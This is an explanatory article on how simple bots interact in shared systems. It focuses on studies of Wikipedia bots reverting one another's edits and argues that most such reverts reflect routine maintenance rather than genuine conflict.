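# Unpredictability in large systems of interacting bots, from Wikipedia's editing bots to conversational agents

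## Bots, shared systems and how bots affect one another

A bot is a computer program that runs continuously, acts without a person approving each step, and reacts to what it finds. Bots correct spelling on Wikipedia, place orders on stock exchanges and answer customers in chat windows. Most of them work alongside other bots and affect one another, often without anyone having arranged it. Programs that are easy to understand individually can together produce results that none of their owners planned. Researchers have looked for such results in encyclopedias, markets and message boards, and more recently in groups of bots that converse using large language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of writing). How unpredictable the results are, and whether they get harder to predict as bots multiply, is disputed.

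### What counts as a bot

*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016; published in PLOS One in 2017), a study of Wikipedia's bots, defines a bot as a program that is persistent, autonomous and reactive. A persistent program runs continuously and can start itself, an autonomous one makes and carries out decisions without human intervention, and a reactive one perceives its surroundings and adapts to them.

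Each of these words excludes some programs. A macro that runs only when someone presses a key is not persistent. A program that posts the same line every hour, regardless of what else happens, is not reactive. Huggle, a tool that lines up suspicious Wikipedia edits for a volunteer to undo with a click, is not autonomous, because it relies on the volunteer to undo them. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) nevertheless discusses Huggle under the heading of semi-automated bots, while Tsvetkova and colleagues count it among the tools that human editors use.

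The definition covers programs of very different complexity. A *simple bot* follows a short fixed rule, such as replacing "teh" with "the" wherever it appears on a page, and does not learn. Eggdrop, which began greeting newcomers to an early internet chat network in 1993, is near the simple end of the range, as are most of Wikipedia's early bots, which were plain scripts. ClueBot NG, which has removed vandalism from the English Wikipedia since 2010, is in the middle. Its job is narrow, but it recognises vandalism with a neural network, a statistical model whose settings come from past examples, rather than a short rule that someone could write down. A *conversational agent* is at the complex end. It reads and writes ordinary language, today usually using a large language model.

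The more complex a bot is, the less people can know in advance about what it will do. The owner of the spelling bot can say what it will do on any page, including pages nobody has written yet, but the owner of a conversational agent can't do the same, because it can receive and produce almost any text. This is a reason to start with simple bots. If surprising results appear among bots with one-line rules, the cleverness of the individual bots can't explain them.

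Wikipedia is a good place to look for simple bots, and on the English edition this is partly because of policy. In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) report that English Wikipedia's editors decided in March 2026 to block content from large language models, after long and sometimes heated discussion.

### Messages and traces

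A *shared system* is a place that several bots can read and change, such as a wiki, a market or a message board. Bots affect one another there by sending messages, or by changing something that another bot reads.

Wikipedia has had a message channel of this sort for years, and *Bots vs. Wikipedians, Anons vs. Logged-Ins* (Steiner, 2014) describes how it works. Whenever a human or a bot changes an article, a chat bot posts a line in a chat room for that language edition. The line gives the article's name, a link to the new version, the editor, and the size and description of the change. Any program can join the room and respond to what appears. Over three days in November 2013, Steiner's program counted 3,805,185 edits to the 287 Wikipedias of the time and to Wikidata, the database of facts they share.

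The other route by which bots affect one another needs no communication channel. One bot changes an article, and another later reads the article and acts on what it finds. Neither bot needs the other's address, and neither owner needs to know that the other exists. Reeves and colleagues call coordination through the traces people leave in an article *stigmergy*, and contrast it with direct coordination on talk pages, where editors discuss what to do. They are writing about human editors, but the distinction also applies fairly well to programs. The same kind of indirect influence occurs in a market when one program's order moves a price that other programs read.

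People design some of this contact. *LLMs in Wikipedia* describes bots that revert a bad edit, warn the user who made it, and notify an administrator once a user has collected several warnings. The warning is designed to be both a message to a person and a mark that a program can count later. Other contact is unintended, such as when two automatic holiday replies start answering each other, or when two spelling bots with different dictionaries visit the same page. Tsvetkova and colleagues write that interaction between bots is inevitable, "whether designed for or not". Contact through traces is probably easier to overlook than contact through messages, because a message has a recipient who may wonder where it came from.

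### A heater and a cooler

Even simple machines can work against each other. Suppose one person buys a heater and sets it to run whenever a room is below 21 degrees, and another buys a cooler for the same room and sets it to run whenever the temperature is above 20. Between 20 and 21 degrees, both machines run.

Each device is predictable on its own. On a cold day the heater warms the room to 21 degrees, stops, and starts again when the room cools. On a hot day the cooler brings the room down to 20 and stops.

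When both devices are in use, at least one is always running, because the heater stops only at 21 degrees or more and the cooler only at 20 or less. Between 20 and 21 degrees, both run. If the room starts at 17 degrees, the heater warms it past 20, the cooler comes on, and the heater keeps going because the room has not yet reached 21. If the two are equally strong and no heat leaks through the walls, the temperature then stays constant and both run indefinitely. If the heater is a little stronger, the room slowly warms to 21, the heater switches off, the cooler immediately lowers the temperature, and the heater starts again. The room then hovers at 21 degrees with the cooler always on. If the cooler is stronger, the room hovers at 20 degrees with the heater always on. The room is comfortable in every case, so the occupants may not notice the problem until they see the electricity bill.

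Neither the heater nor the cooler is faulty, and each would pass a technician's test. The problem is that the heater's setting is higher than the cooler's. If the two settings were swapped, so that the heater ran below 20 degrees and the cooler above 21, the machines would no longer work against each other, and both would be off between 20 and 21. Studying either device alone would not have revealed the problem. The devices exchanged no messages, but they shared the air in the room, and each changed the temperature that the other measured.

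Anyone who compared the two manuals could have worked out the result in this example beforehand, so it was unplanned but not unpredictable in any deep sense. Someone might well make that comparison for two devices in one room, but this is much less likely with hundreds of devices, separate owners and millions of rooms.

### How Wikipedia works, and what its bots do

Wikipedia comes close to that larger case. Volunteers write and maintain it, and each language edition has its own pages and, to some extent, its own rules. In May 2026 the English edition had 7,184,429 articles, according to Wikipedia's statistics page. Articles made up about a ninth of its 65.6 million pages. The other pages include talk pages for discussing articles, pages where users leave each other messages, and pages for policies, categories and redirects from one title to another.

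With some restrictions, anyone can edit a page. Each saved edit creates a new version, and the software keeps the old ones in a version history that records when each change was made and by which account. A *revert* is an edit that undoes someone's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. For example, suppose a bot changes a link in version 40 of an article, creating version 41, and another editor then saves version 42 with the same text as version 40. Version 42 is a revert. Readers who open the article now see version 42, but version 41 stays in the history.

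Because a revert restores an earlier text exactly, a computer can find it without understanding the language. Tsvetkova and colleagues calculated a short fingerprint, called a hash, of the full article after every edit and looked for hashes that matched earlier ones. This method misses edits that undo a change but also alter something else, even a comma. Reverts are routine, making up 4 to 6% of all edits by the rough estimate on Wikipedia's statistics page.

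Wikipedia's bot policy requires bots to be harmless, useful and approved, and to run from accounts separate from their owners'. The account name usually contains the word "bot". This helps researchers because the public record then shows which program changed which page and when, which stock exchanges and social media rarely reveal. Counting the bots still takes work. Tsvetkova and colleagues began with 6,627 suspicious account names, checked the user pages behind them, and ended with 1,549 bots whose owners they could identify, across 13 language editions. Reeves and colleagues found 2,164 bots in a Wikipedia category that is supposed to list all of them, but could retrieve account numbers for only 1,710.

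The first large-scale bot operation began in October 2002, when Derek Ramsey built a bot that used a single template to add articles about towns in the United States. Bots have since written whole encyclopedias this way. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has more articles than any other except English, although it has few active users. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026), a report for the Pew Research Center, attributes this to Lsjbot, a program by the linguist Sverker Johansson. Most bots do simpler jobs, such as fixing links, checking spelling, removing vandalism, updating statistics and greeting newcomers. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automatic writing for Wikipedia, cites a typology with nine kinds of bot.

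*Editing bots* change articles directly, whereas other bots only gather data or flag suspected problems. Among the editing bots, those that maintained links between an article and its counterparts in other languages did much of the early work. Until 2013 each language edition stored its own links, so a bot maintaining the links for the article on Estonia had to visit many pages that other bots were also visiting. Wikidata then began to store the links centrally.

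Bots can work against each other even when they are very similar. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) points out that Wikipedia's bots share the purpose of improving articles and that many run on the same underlying code, so one could almost regard them as copies of a single program. Yet they behave differently depending on who runs them and in which language edition. Similarly, the heater and the cooler could have identical thermostats and still work against each other if their owners set conflicting temperatures.

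Bots made about 15% of edits across all language editions of Wikipedia in 2014, according to Tsvetkova and colleagues, who took the figure from a paper by Steiner. That figure still circulates but is out of date. According to the December 2025 version of Wikipedia's statistics page, bots made 71 million of the 180 million edits in 2024, or about 39%. The next version of the page gives 47 million out of 172 million for 2025, or about 27%. Bots made about a third fewer edits in 2025 than in 2024, while human editors made more. On the English Wikipedia alone, the bot share fell from a third to about 18% over the same period.

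Swings of this size make any single percentage a poor guide. They probably occur because a small number of bots make a disproportionate number of the edits, as Reeves and colleagues note, so the start or end of one big job can change the total. The share also varies between wikis. Digital Trends' *bots that make wikipedia work* reports a study of 1,601 bots, which found that they accounted for around 10% of activity on Wikipedia and 88% on Wikidata. In some small language editions, bots have made nearly every edit. Bots make up a much smaller share of editors, usually less than one account in a thousand in the first decade.

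### Sorting internet bots by intent and activity

Wikipedia's bots are a small and unusually well-behaved part of the whole bot population. Tsvetkova and colleagues sorted internet bots by what they do and by whether their makers mean well. *Even good bots fight and a typology of Internet bots* (Yasseri, 2017), a note by one of the study's four authors, presents the result as a first typology of its kind. Benevolent bots are meant to support human users or cooperate with them, while malevolent bots are meant to exploit human users and "compete negatively with them".

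| Activity | Benevolent examples | Malevolent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Collect information | Web crawlers, research bots | Bots that harvest e-mail addresses or private data |
| Execute actions | Anti-vandalism bots, chat moderators | Viruses, click-fraud bots, auction bots, high-frequency trading algorithms |
| Generate content | Wikipedia's editing bots, alert services | Advertising spam, fake reviews |
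| Emulate humans | Customer service bots | False profiles on dating sites, fake grassroots campaigners |

High-frequency trading algorithms, which buy and sell securities within fractions of a second, look out of place in the same cell of the table as computer viruses. Tsvetkova and colleagues explain that these algorithms exploit markets in ways that increase volatility and cause flash crashes, in which prices collapse within minutes. But the table's columns are supposed to record intended effects, and hardly any trading firm intends to cause a crash rather than make a profit. One can defend the placement on the ground that the profit comes at the expense of other traders, which would be a sort of exploitation. The crash, however, may result from many programs reacting to one another's orders, in which case it would be little evidence of what any one maker intended.

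Whether bots are meant to help or harm people also does not determine how they affect one another. Many malevolent bots cooperate smoothly because one operator runs them as a *botnet*, a network of programs under common control. Wikipedia's editing bots are benevolent, but their owners work separately, and the bots often undo one another's edits.

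## How often Wikipedia's bots undid one another's edits

Tsvetkova and colleagues studied how often bots undid one another's edits and whether the pattern resembled disputes between people. They took every edit in 13 language editions from Wikipedia's launch on 15 January 2001 to a date between February 2010 and October 2011, depending on when they collected each edition's data. The 13 include the four largest editions and much smaller ones, such as Romanian and Hebrew.

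### Who reverted whom

Matching hashes identifies reverts, but not which editors were bots. To find the bots, Tsvetkova and colleagues considered accounts that had "bot" in their names or that Wikipedia listed as active bots in August 2015. Only 1,549 of these 6,627 accounts remained, because most of those they checked by hand belonged to vandals or ordinary people.

They then merged each owner's bots into one, because these were usually successive versions of the same program. The study's "per bot" figures are therefore per owner, and the English edition has 319 owners. They also separated out "vandals", meaning people whose every edit someone had reverted. This label catches some newcomers who made two bad edits and gave up, but such people hardly take part in long disputes, so misclassifying them probably matters little.

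One revert can erase several edits. If version 45 of an article restores version 40, it removes versions 41 to 44, which four different editors may have written. Tsvetkova and colleagues count only the author of version 41 as reverted. Each revert thus adds one entry to their data, which records who reverted whom, when, and in which article, but not what the edit changed or why.

### Measuring a back-and-forth

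For each pair of editors, A and B, the researchers plotted a line over time that starts at zero, goes up by one whenever A reverts B, and goes down by one whenever B reverts A. They described each line with three numbers.

*Latency* is the typical time between successive reverts, calculated by averaging the base-10 logarithms of the gaps in seconds. Using logarithms keeps one long gap from dominating the average. If a pair has one gap of 100 seconds and another of 1,000,000 seconds (about 12 days), the logarithms are 2 and 6. Their average is 4, which corresponds to 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours. The ordinary average would be nearly six days.

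*Imbalance* measures how one-sided the pair's reverts were in total. If A reverted B *a* times and B reverted A *b* times, the imbalance is |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*). It is 0 if both made the same number of reverts and 1 if only one of them made any.

*Reciprocity* measures how often the two editors took turns. A turning point is a place in the sequence where the next revert comes from the other editor. Reciprocity is the number of turning points divided by the largest possible number, which is *a* + *b* − 1.

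The table works these out for three sequences of six reverts. Each letter stands for the bot that made the revert.

| Sequence | Height of the line after each revert | Imbalance | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABABAB | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 5/5 = 1 |
| AAAAAA | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 0/5 = 0 |
| AAABBB | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 1/5 = 0.2 |

AAABBB is the reason for having both measures. The totals are equal, as in ABABAB, but the bots changed places only once.

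The line for a pair combines all their reverts in one language edition, across all articles. ABABAB may therefore describe two bots fighting over one sentence, or six unrelated reverts on six articles. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Xqbot undid more than 2,000 of Darknessbot's edits in 2009 and 2010, and Darknessbot undid more than 1,700 of Xqbot's. These reverts were spread over 3,629 articles, or about one per article, so on nearly all of them one bot must have reverted the other once without being reverted back. Yet the pair's imbalance is about 0.08, which looks like a very even fight.

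This pair was not unusual. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) found that after 93.2% of bot-bot reverts on English articles, the other bot did not revert back on the same article. In the figures below, "reciprocated" means only that each bot reverted the other somewhere.

### 105 reverts against 3

On the English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the period, while the average person reverted other people 3 times. The bots' average was therefore about 35 times as high. *Computer bots are more like humans than you might think* (2017), the Oxford Internet Institute's press release about the study, mistakenly describes the 105 as "three times the rate of human reverts".

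Even the correct ratio is a poor measure of how prone bots are to conflict, because bots edit so much more than people do. It is fairer to compare reverts with total edits. Tsvetkova and colleagues also give these figures, and the table shows them for five of the editions.

| Edition | Reverts of other bots, per bot | Same, per 1,000 bot edits | Reverts of other people, per person | Same, per 1,000 human edits |
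|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 104.6 | 2 | 3.1 | 79 |
| Portuguese | 185.0 | 6 | 2.3 | 66 |
| German | 24.1 | 4 | 2.2 | 69 |
| Arabic | 161.7 | 11 | 2.2 | 44 |
| Hungarian | 66.8 | 4 | 2.4 | 16 |

Per edit, however, bots reverted one another less often than people did in all 13 editions. In the English edition, bots did so about twice per thousand edits and people 79 times. Even the Arabic bots, which had the highest rate of any bots in the study, had a lower rate than the Hungarian editors, who had the lowest of any people. The English averages imply roughly 33,000 reverts between bots and nearly 13 million between people. Tsvetkova and colleagues say that the higher count per bot does not mean that bots fight more than humans.

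The same correction weakens the study's evidence for cultural differences. Portuguese bots reverted one another almost eight times as often as German bots, but Tsvetkova and colleagues wrote that the difference disappears after allowing for the larger number of edits by Portuguese bots. On their rounded figures, it shrinks to 6 reverts per thousand edits against 4, which leaves much less for national editing habits to explain. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* later still cited a sevenfold gap as evidence that one technology can have vastly different outcomes in different environments.

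Reverts between bots kept increasing throughout the decade, even though growth in the number of bots and in their activity levelled off after 2008. The share of bot pairs in which each reverted the other stayed about level, or perhaps rose slightly. Tsvetkova and colleagues infer that bot owners had not learned to identify conflicts faster. This follows only if the reverts were conflicts, because owners who looked at them and saw nothing wrong would also have left them alone.

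### Slower than people, and more mutual

Bots were much slower than people to revert one another. Reverts between two bots were typically about a month apart. For two people, the gaps clustered around 2 minutes, 24 hours and one year.

Tsvetkova and colleagues give two likely reasons why bots respond more slowly than people. People can respond at once because they use tools that report changes to chosen articles as they happen, while bots work systematically through large numbers of articles. Wikipedia also usually requires bots to wait ten seconds between edits, or five for those removing vandalism. A bot that edits every ten seconds can make 8,640 edits a day, or about 260,000 a month, so a bot with a job that large may take weeks to return to an article where another bot has undone its work. In *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor*, a June 2017 interview (Yasseri,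 Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017), Yasseri says that human conflicts heat up quickly and then disappear, whereas reverts between bots come in a steady flow that may last for years.

Among pairs on English Wikipedia with at least one revert between them, bot pairs were also more likely to have reverts in both directions (46%, compared with 9% of human pairs). Part of this gap may simply reflect the number of reverts per pair. A pair with only one revert can't have reverts in both directions, and people who make three reverts in ten years will often be in such pairs. If a pair has six reverts, each equally likely to go either way, there is a 97% chance of at least one in each direction, even if neither editor is responding to the other.

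A baseline would help to distinguish reverts made in response to earlier ones from coincidence. *Dynamics of Disagreement* (2016), a study of reverts between Wikipedia editors, uses a null model to calculate how often and how quickly pairs of reverts would occur through ordinary editing and Wikipedia's rules alone, and compares the results with the pairs observed. Tsvetkova and colleagues report no such baseline for the bots' mutual reverts.

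One of their comparisons, however, avoids the worst of the problem because it includes only pairs with more than five reverts. They sorted these pairs by latency, imbalance and reciprocity using *k-means clustering*, which divides data into a chosen number of groups so that the members of each group are as similar as possible. With four groups, the English pairs divide as follows.

| Type of pair | Shape of the line | Bot pairs | Human pairs |
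|---|---|---|---|
| Fast unbalanced | Smooth and almost vertical | 20% | 43% |
| Slow unbalanced | Smooth and diagonal | 28% | 14% |
| Somewhat balanced | Somewhat jagged, crosses zero | 40% | 19% |
| Well balanced | Very jagged, stays around zero | 12% | 23% |

Bots and humans differ most clearly in the first row, a quick series of reverts by one side. This is the most common kind of long human dispute on the English Wikipedia, and it is much rarer among bots. In the other 12 editions, it makes up 1% to 14% of bot pairs and 29% to 52% of human pairs.

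The claim that bots are more balanced than people is weaker, at least for English, where the two balanced types together make up 52% of bot pairs and 42% of human pairs. The *well balanced* type, which is closest to ABABAB, is more common among people in the English, German, French and Persian editions. The claim has more support in other editions. In the Japanese edition, the two balanced types make up 67% of bot pairs and 35% of human pairs. Bot pairs were also generally more balanced in the smaller editions.

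The four types are also partly a product of the method, since k-means divides data into however many groups the researcher specifies. Tsvetkova and colleagues used two tests to choose the number. The *elbow method* looks for the point after which adding another group no longer makes the groups much tighter, and it supported using four. The *silhouette method*, which measures how well separated the groups are, indicated that the data do not cluster well and that separation got worse as the number of groups increased. The researchers kept the four types because they made intuitive sense, and they do not claim that the types are natural to the data. Similarly, dividing people into short, medium and tall can show that one population has more tall people than another, even if there is no gap between medium and tall.

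### Bots that maintained links between languages

Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions. Before Wikidata, each page had its own list of these links, and the software did not check whether the lists agreed (Bolikowski, 2009, *Scale-free topology of the interlanguage links in Wikipedia*). Ideally, all the pages on one subject would link to one another and to no other pages, with at most one page per language. Bots tried to complete the lists using two rules. If the English page linked to the German one, a bot added a link back. If the German page also linked to a French one, a bot added a link from the English page to the French.

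These rules work well as long as every link is right. If someone links a page to the wrong subject, following the same rules spreads the mistake to other languages. In a network of articles with 11.5 million pages and 89 million links, Bolikowski found that incoherent edits and obvious mistakes had joined separate subjects.

Tsvetkova and colleagues support their explanation with two patterns. The same bots made most of the reverts in every edition, and several of the busiest, including Xqbot, EmausBot, SieBot and VolkovBot, specialised in these links. The articles with the most bot-bot reverts also tended to be the same across languages, including those on Estonia, Uzbekistan, Niels Bohr and Arnold Schwarzenegger, whereas people mostly fought over local subjects that differed between editions. The overlap in articles would be surprising if the bots' conflicts had arisen from something within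 each edition.

The researchers suggest that the editions' slightly different naming rules caused the disagreements, and that the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate. The evidence for the link bots' role is good, but the explanation about their owners is less certain because the researchers did not study what the owners did. In *Wikipedia bots fight* (Halfaker, Konieczny and Bayer, 2017), a review of recent research, Halfaker disputes Yasseri's remark to reporters that the bots lacked central supervision. He points to the Bot Approvals Group, which oversees bots on the English Wikipedia, and to similar groups elsewhere. His objection is fair on supervision but only partly addresses coordination, since a group that approves bots for one edition may not know another edition's naming rules.

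In the interview, Yasseri calls the antagonism surprising because the bots share a goal, unlike trading programs, which compete. Floridi concludes that "not even good mechanisms ensure a good outcome" without rules that promote collaboration. A shared goal is perhaps a weaker reason to expect harmony than Yasseri suggests, because two bots that both aim for correct links can have different information about which link is correct.

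When they published, Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that the conflict no longer occurred on Wikipedia, because link bots largely accounted for their results and bot activity fell after Wikidata took over the language links in early 2013. Their data do not cover the later years, and they leave open whether the conflict moved to Wikidata along with the bots. Their belief that the conflict had ended on Wikipedia is still an important qualification, but the Oxford Internet Institute left it out of the press release, which presents the findings as a warning for builders of autonomous vehicles. The researchers also caution that Wikipedia's bots, which need approval and which other editors can watch, may not represent bots elsewhere.

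### Whether bots are as unpredictable as people

The study's best-known conclusion is that bots on Wikipedia "behave and interact as unpredictably and as inefficiently as the humans", although in quantitatively different ways. The claim about inefficiency is at least debatable, and the rate of reverts per edit counts against it. The claim about unpredictability is harder to assess because none of the study's metrics measures predictability. Latency describes the pace of past reverts, while imbalance and reciprocity describe who made them.

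Someone could test the claim by using the reverts up to 2008 to forecast which pairs would revert each other in 2009, how often, and after how long. The claim would pass this test if the forecasts were as poor for bots as for people. Tsvetkova and colleagues did not attempt this.

The reported measures give mixed hints about how such a test would turn out. The timing of bots' reverts looks easier to forecast than that of humans' because the gaps between bot reverts have one typical length, while the gaps between human reverts have three. Forecasting would also be easier because a small set of bots made most of the reverts and the same articles were involved in many languages.

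It may be harder to predict who will make the next revert when the editors are bots. Prediction is easy at both extremes of reciprocity, where the obvious guess is B after ABABA and A after AAAAA. It is hardest in the middle, and the most common type among English bots, *somewhat balanced*, has intermediate reciprocity. Intermediate reciprocity suggests that the next revert is hard to predict but doesn't prove it. The sequence AABBAABB has a reciprocity of 3/7, close to the middle of the scale, yet anyone who notices the pattern can continue it.

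Some of the disagreement may come from using "unpredictable" to mean "unexpected". Tsvetkova and colleagues assume that people would naturally expect interactions between simple programs to be uneventful, then show that these interactions were not. The finding contradicts what people had expected, but it leaves open whether someone who knew the link bots' rules, and the different names each edition used, could have predicted the reverts. Tsvetkova and colleagues' reasoning about Wikidata suggests that this was possible to some extent, because they inferred from the cause of the reverts when the reverts would stop.

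## When one bot undoing another counts as conflict

In March 2013 the bot Addbot undid 146,614 edits that other bots had made to the English Wikipedia. Within three weeks, it deleted links between language editions that dozens of bots had added and corrected over several years. If every revert between bots counted as conflict, this would be the largest bot conflict on record.

Addbot's deletions were in fact a clean-up, because Wikidata had begun to store the links centrally and the copies in each article were no longer needed. Addbot's owner, Adam Shoreland, worked for Wikimedia Deutschland, a Berlin organisation that supports Wikipedia. On 14 February he proposed the job to the Bot Approvals Group, which discussed and approved it within two days. For each English article, Addbot checked whether Wikidata had an entry, fetched the links listed there, and deleted the same links from the article.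 Shoreland also asked other language editions for approval and kept a public page showing where the bot would run, and nobody raised a major objection.

Geiger and Halfaker begin their 2017 replication with this case. The first study's data ended before 2013, so Tsvetkova and colleagues never counted Addbot's edits as conflict, though their method would have. The size of the clean-up also depends on the counting method. Geiger and Halfaker counted 99,694 bot-bot reverts in total on English articles in 2013, well below 146,614. The most likely reasons are that one revert can erase several edits and that the larger number may include pages other than articles.

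### A second count, in seven editions

Geiger is an ethnographer, and Halfaker was then a research scientist at the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia. They wanted to know how many reverts between bots were real conflicts and how many resembled Addbot's. The first study's published data had too little detail about each edit to answer this, so they built a new dataset from Wikipedia's records. It covers the English, German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese editions from January 2001 to the end of 2016 and contains 924,945 reverts between bots, 561,936 of them on articles.

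Many of the other reverts between bots are on pages that work as queues. On one English Wikipedia page, where people and bots report suspected vandals to administrators, bots reverted one another 54,946 times. An anti-vandalism bot such as ClueBot NG adds a report, and a second bot deletes it once an administrator has dealt with it. If nothing else has changed, the deletion restores the page's earlier text exactly, so it counts as a revert even though the two bots are carrying out steps in the same process.

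The new dataset differs from the first study's in its dates, its languages and how it treats a revert that erases several edits. Tsvetkova and colleagues count only the author of the earliest erased edit as reverted. Geiger and Halfaker say they follow the same method but describe keeping the latest edit, so the two datasets may list different bots as reverted.

Geiger and Halfaker looked first at the time between an edit and the revert that undid it, rather than the time between successive reverts. The median was 62 days across the seven editions and 138 days in the English edition. Two bots that keep visiting a page and are programmed to put different text on it would usually undo each other sooner than that. After months or years, the facts or Wikipedia's rules may well have changed.

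They then counted how many times the same two bots had reverted each other on the same article. For 93.9% of article reverts, the count was one, meaning the bot whose edit was undone did not revert back. Another 4.5% belonged to exchanges of two reverts and about 1.5% to longer ones. Long exchanges on a single article were therefore rare, but this doesn't rule out conflict, because bots with opposed rules could clash just once on each of thousands of articles.

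Geiger and Halfaker could get no further on the question with statistics, so they read individual cases. They call their approach *trace ethnography*, which means interpreting logs as an experienced member of the community would. Starting from a single revert, they looked up what had changed on the page, what each bot's owner had asked permission to do, what people had said about it on talk pages, and which policies were in force at the time.

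### Xqbot, Darknessbot and a dash

One of their cases involves Xqbot and Darknessbot, the pair that undid thousands of each other's edits in 2009 and 2010. The researchers behind the first study had mentioned these bots to reporters as an example of conflict. Both were fixing *double redirects*. A redirect is a page with no text of its own that sends readers to an article under another title. If page A redirects to B, and someone renames B to C, B becomes a redirect too, and a reader who opens A has to pass through B to reach C. A bot can repair this by making A point directly to C.

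The English article on relations between Japan and the United States originally had a hyphen in its title. After the first renaming, the old title became a redirect, and the redirect's text changed as follows.

| Date | What people did | What bots did | Where the old title then pointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | An editor replaced the hyphen with a longer dash | Nothing | Title with a dash |
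| February 2009 | A second editor put spaces around the dash | Xqbot updated the redirect within five hours | Title with a spaced dash |
| Seven months later | A third editor removed the spaces | Darknessbot updated the redirect | Title with a dash |

The last version of the redirect is identical to the first, so Darknessbot's edit reverted Xqbot's. Other redirects to the article needed the same repair, so one person's decision about two spaces led Darknessbot to make 24 more such reverts within a few minutes.

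The two bots were running the same code, from a free toolkit that many bot owners use. It didn't matter which reached a page first. Even the people involved may not have disagreed much, since each cited Wikipedia's style guide, which had apparently changed in the meantime. Halfaker and colleagues give a slower example in their earlier review. One editor renamed the article on the Iranian cleric Mohammad Beheshti in 2006, and another restored the old title two years later. A different bot fixed the redirect each time, and the second fix undid the first.

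Links between language editions had a similar problem before Wikidata. When someone renamed the English article on Japan and the United States, bots had to correct the link to it in every other edition. When someone restored the old title, bots had to change all those links back. This suggests another explanation for the first study's finding that the articles with the most bot-bot reverts were often the same across languages. A few renamings in one edition could produce reverts in all the others, even if every bot was only updating links to match the current title.

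### Incompatible results

*Bot conflict* is repeated undoing caused by two bots' rules that, as they actually run, require incompatible results. The heater and the cooler were in conflict because no temperature would switch both off. Xqbot and Darknessbot were not, because a redirect to the article's current title satisfied both bots' rules. Once every redirect pointed to that title, both bots would have left the pages alone until someone renamed the article again.

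If Xqbot had been the only bot, it would have changed the redirects in February and changed them back seven months later, undoing its own work. Real bots do revert themselves. *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, a 2021 student paper by Newcomb and Mangane, examined four busy bots on the English Wikipedia. One of them, AvicBot, keeps lists of pages in certain categories, such as pages proposed for deletion. It later undid nearly all its edits in the sample because the lists kept changing. When a bot would make the same reverts on its own, the presence of a second bot can't be what caused them.

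The definition refers to rules "as they actually run" because a bot with a bug follows a rule that its owner never intended. The word "repeated" excludes one-time clean-ups. Addbot's clean-up might have turned into a conflict if other bots had kept adding links to the same articles, since Addbot would have kept deleting them, but Wikidata had made those bots' work unnecessary.

Geiger and Halfaker also separate conflict between bots from conflict about bots, in which people argue over what bots should do. People may argue for weeks about a proposed bot that never makes an edit, and two bots may undo each other's work for years while their owners agree or have never heard of each other.

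### Sorting half a million reverts

A few well-chosen cases can show that not every revert is a conflict, but they can't show how many are. To estimate this, Geiger and Halfaker used *edit summaries*, the short notes that accompany edits. The English edition requires its bots to leave informative ones. They wrote a search pattern for one kind of bot job, labelled every revert whose summary matched, and checked a random sample to see whether the labels were right. They then examined the remaining reverts and wrote another pattern, eventually producing more than 60.

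The table gives the main results for articles. The column for links combines two groups that Geiger and Halfaker identified in different ways.

| Edition | Fixing double redirects | Maintaining links between languages | Identified as a bot fight | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.2% | 49.4% | 1.39% | 1.07% |
| Spanish | 14.0% | 79.1% | 0.02% | 4.69% |
| Chinese | 8.6% | 89.0% | 0.01% | 1.85% |
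| French | 5.8% | 91.2% | None | 1.82% |
| Portuguese | 3.1% | 91.8% | None | 4.94% |
| German | 1.8% | 95.5% | 0.03% | 2.56% |
| Japanese | 0.9% | 94.0% | None | 5.14% |

Redirects and links account for 95.8% of the article reverts. Some of the remainder is also routine. For example, when an administrator locks a page against editing, one bot adds a notice to the page and another removes it when the lock expires. These reverts cluster at 7 and 30 days, the usual lengths of a lock.

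About 3.5% of the reverts were identified as fights, were unclassified, or had the word "revert" in the summary, so Geiger and Halfaker put the share of real conflict at no more than 4%. They also give a lower estimate of about 0.5%, or 3,007 reverts. This estimate counts only reverts that came within 180 days of the edit they undid, belonged to a series between the same two bots on the same page, and had summaries that didn't indicate routine work.

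Before that last step, there were 30,642 such reverts, or about 5.5% of the total. The difference between 5.5% and 0.5% depends entirely on how one interprets the summaries. If one judged by behaviour alone and counted every fairly quick back-and-forth on one page as a conflict, the estimate would be ten times as high, though still a small share of the total.

More than half of these 30,642 reverts, about 16,500, concerned links between languages, and the two studies differ most over this group. Geiger and Halfaker think these reverts followed renamings, as those on redirects did, while Tsvetkova and colleagues suspected that naming rules differed between editions. Bots could also have had different information about which foreign article was the right match, so that each kept restoring a link that the other treated as wrong. An edit summary that records a bot changing a link fits any of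 these explanations. Geiger and Halfaker's detailed case covers redirects, and they explain the links only in general terms, so it seems quite possible that some of the link reverts were real conflicts.

The 0.5% is also an average over 16 years. About 41% of the English article reverts happened in 2013, when bots were removing links that Wikidata had replaced, and the first study ended before then. The median time before an English revert also rose, from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016. Geiger and Halfaker suggest that it rose partly because bots came into conflict less often as the editions set firmer rules for approving them. If they are right, the share of conflict was probably higher in the years that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied.

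### How both counts can be right

The first study found that in 46% of the pairs of English bots with any reverts between them, each bot had reverted the other. The second found that on English articles 93.2% of reverts between bots went unanswered. These findings are compatible because the first is a percentage of pairs and includes reverts on any article, while the second is a percentage of reverts and counts a revert as answered only if the answer was on the same article.

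Suppose two bots that fix redirects revert each other 100 times on 100 different pages, 55 times in one direction and 45 in the other. The first study would count one pair of bots with reverts in both directions, so its share of such pairs would be 100%. The second would count 100 reverts, none answered on the same page, so its share of unanswered reverts would also be 100%. If a second pair of bots had a single revert between them, the first figure would fall to 50%, while the second would stay at 100%. The real bots Xqbot and Darknessbot were close to the 100-page example, with about one revert per article.

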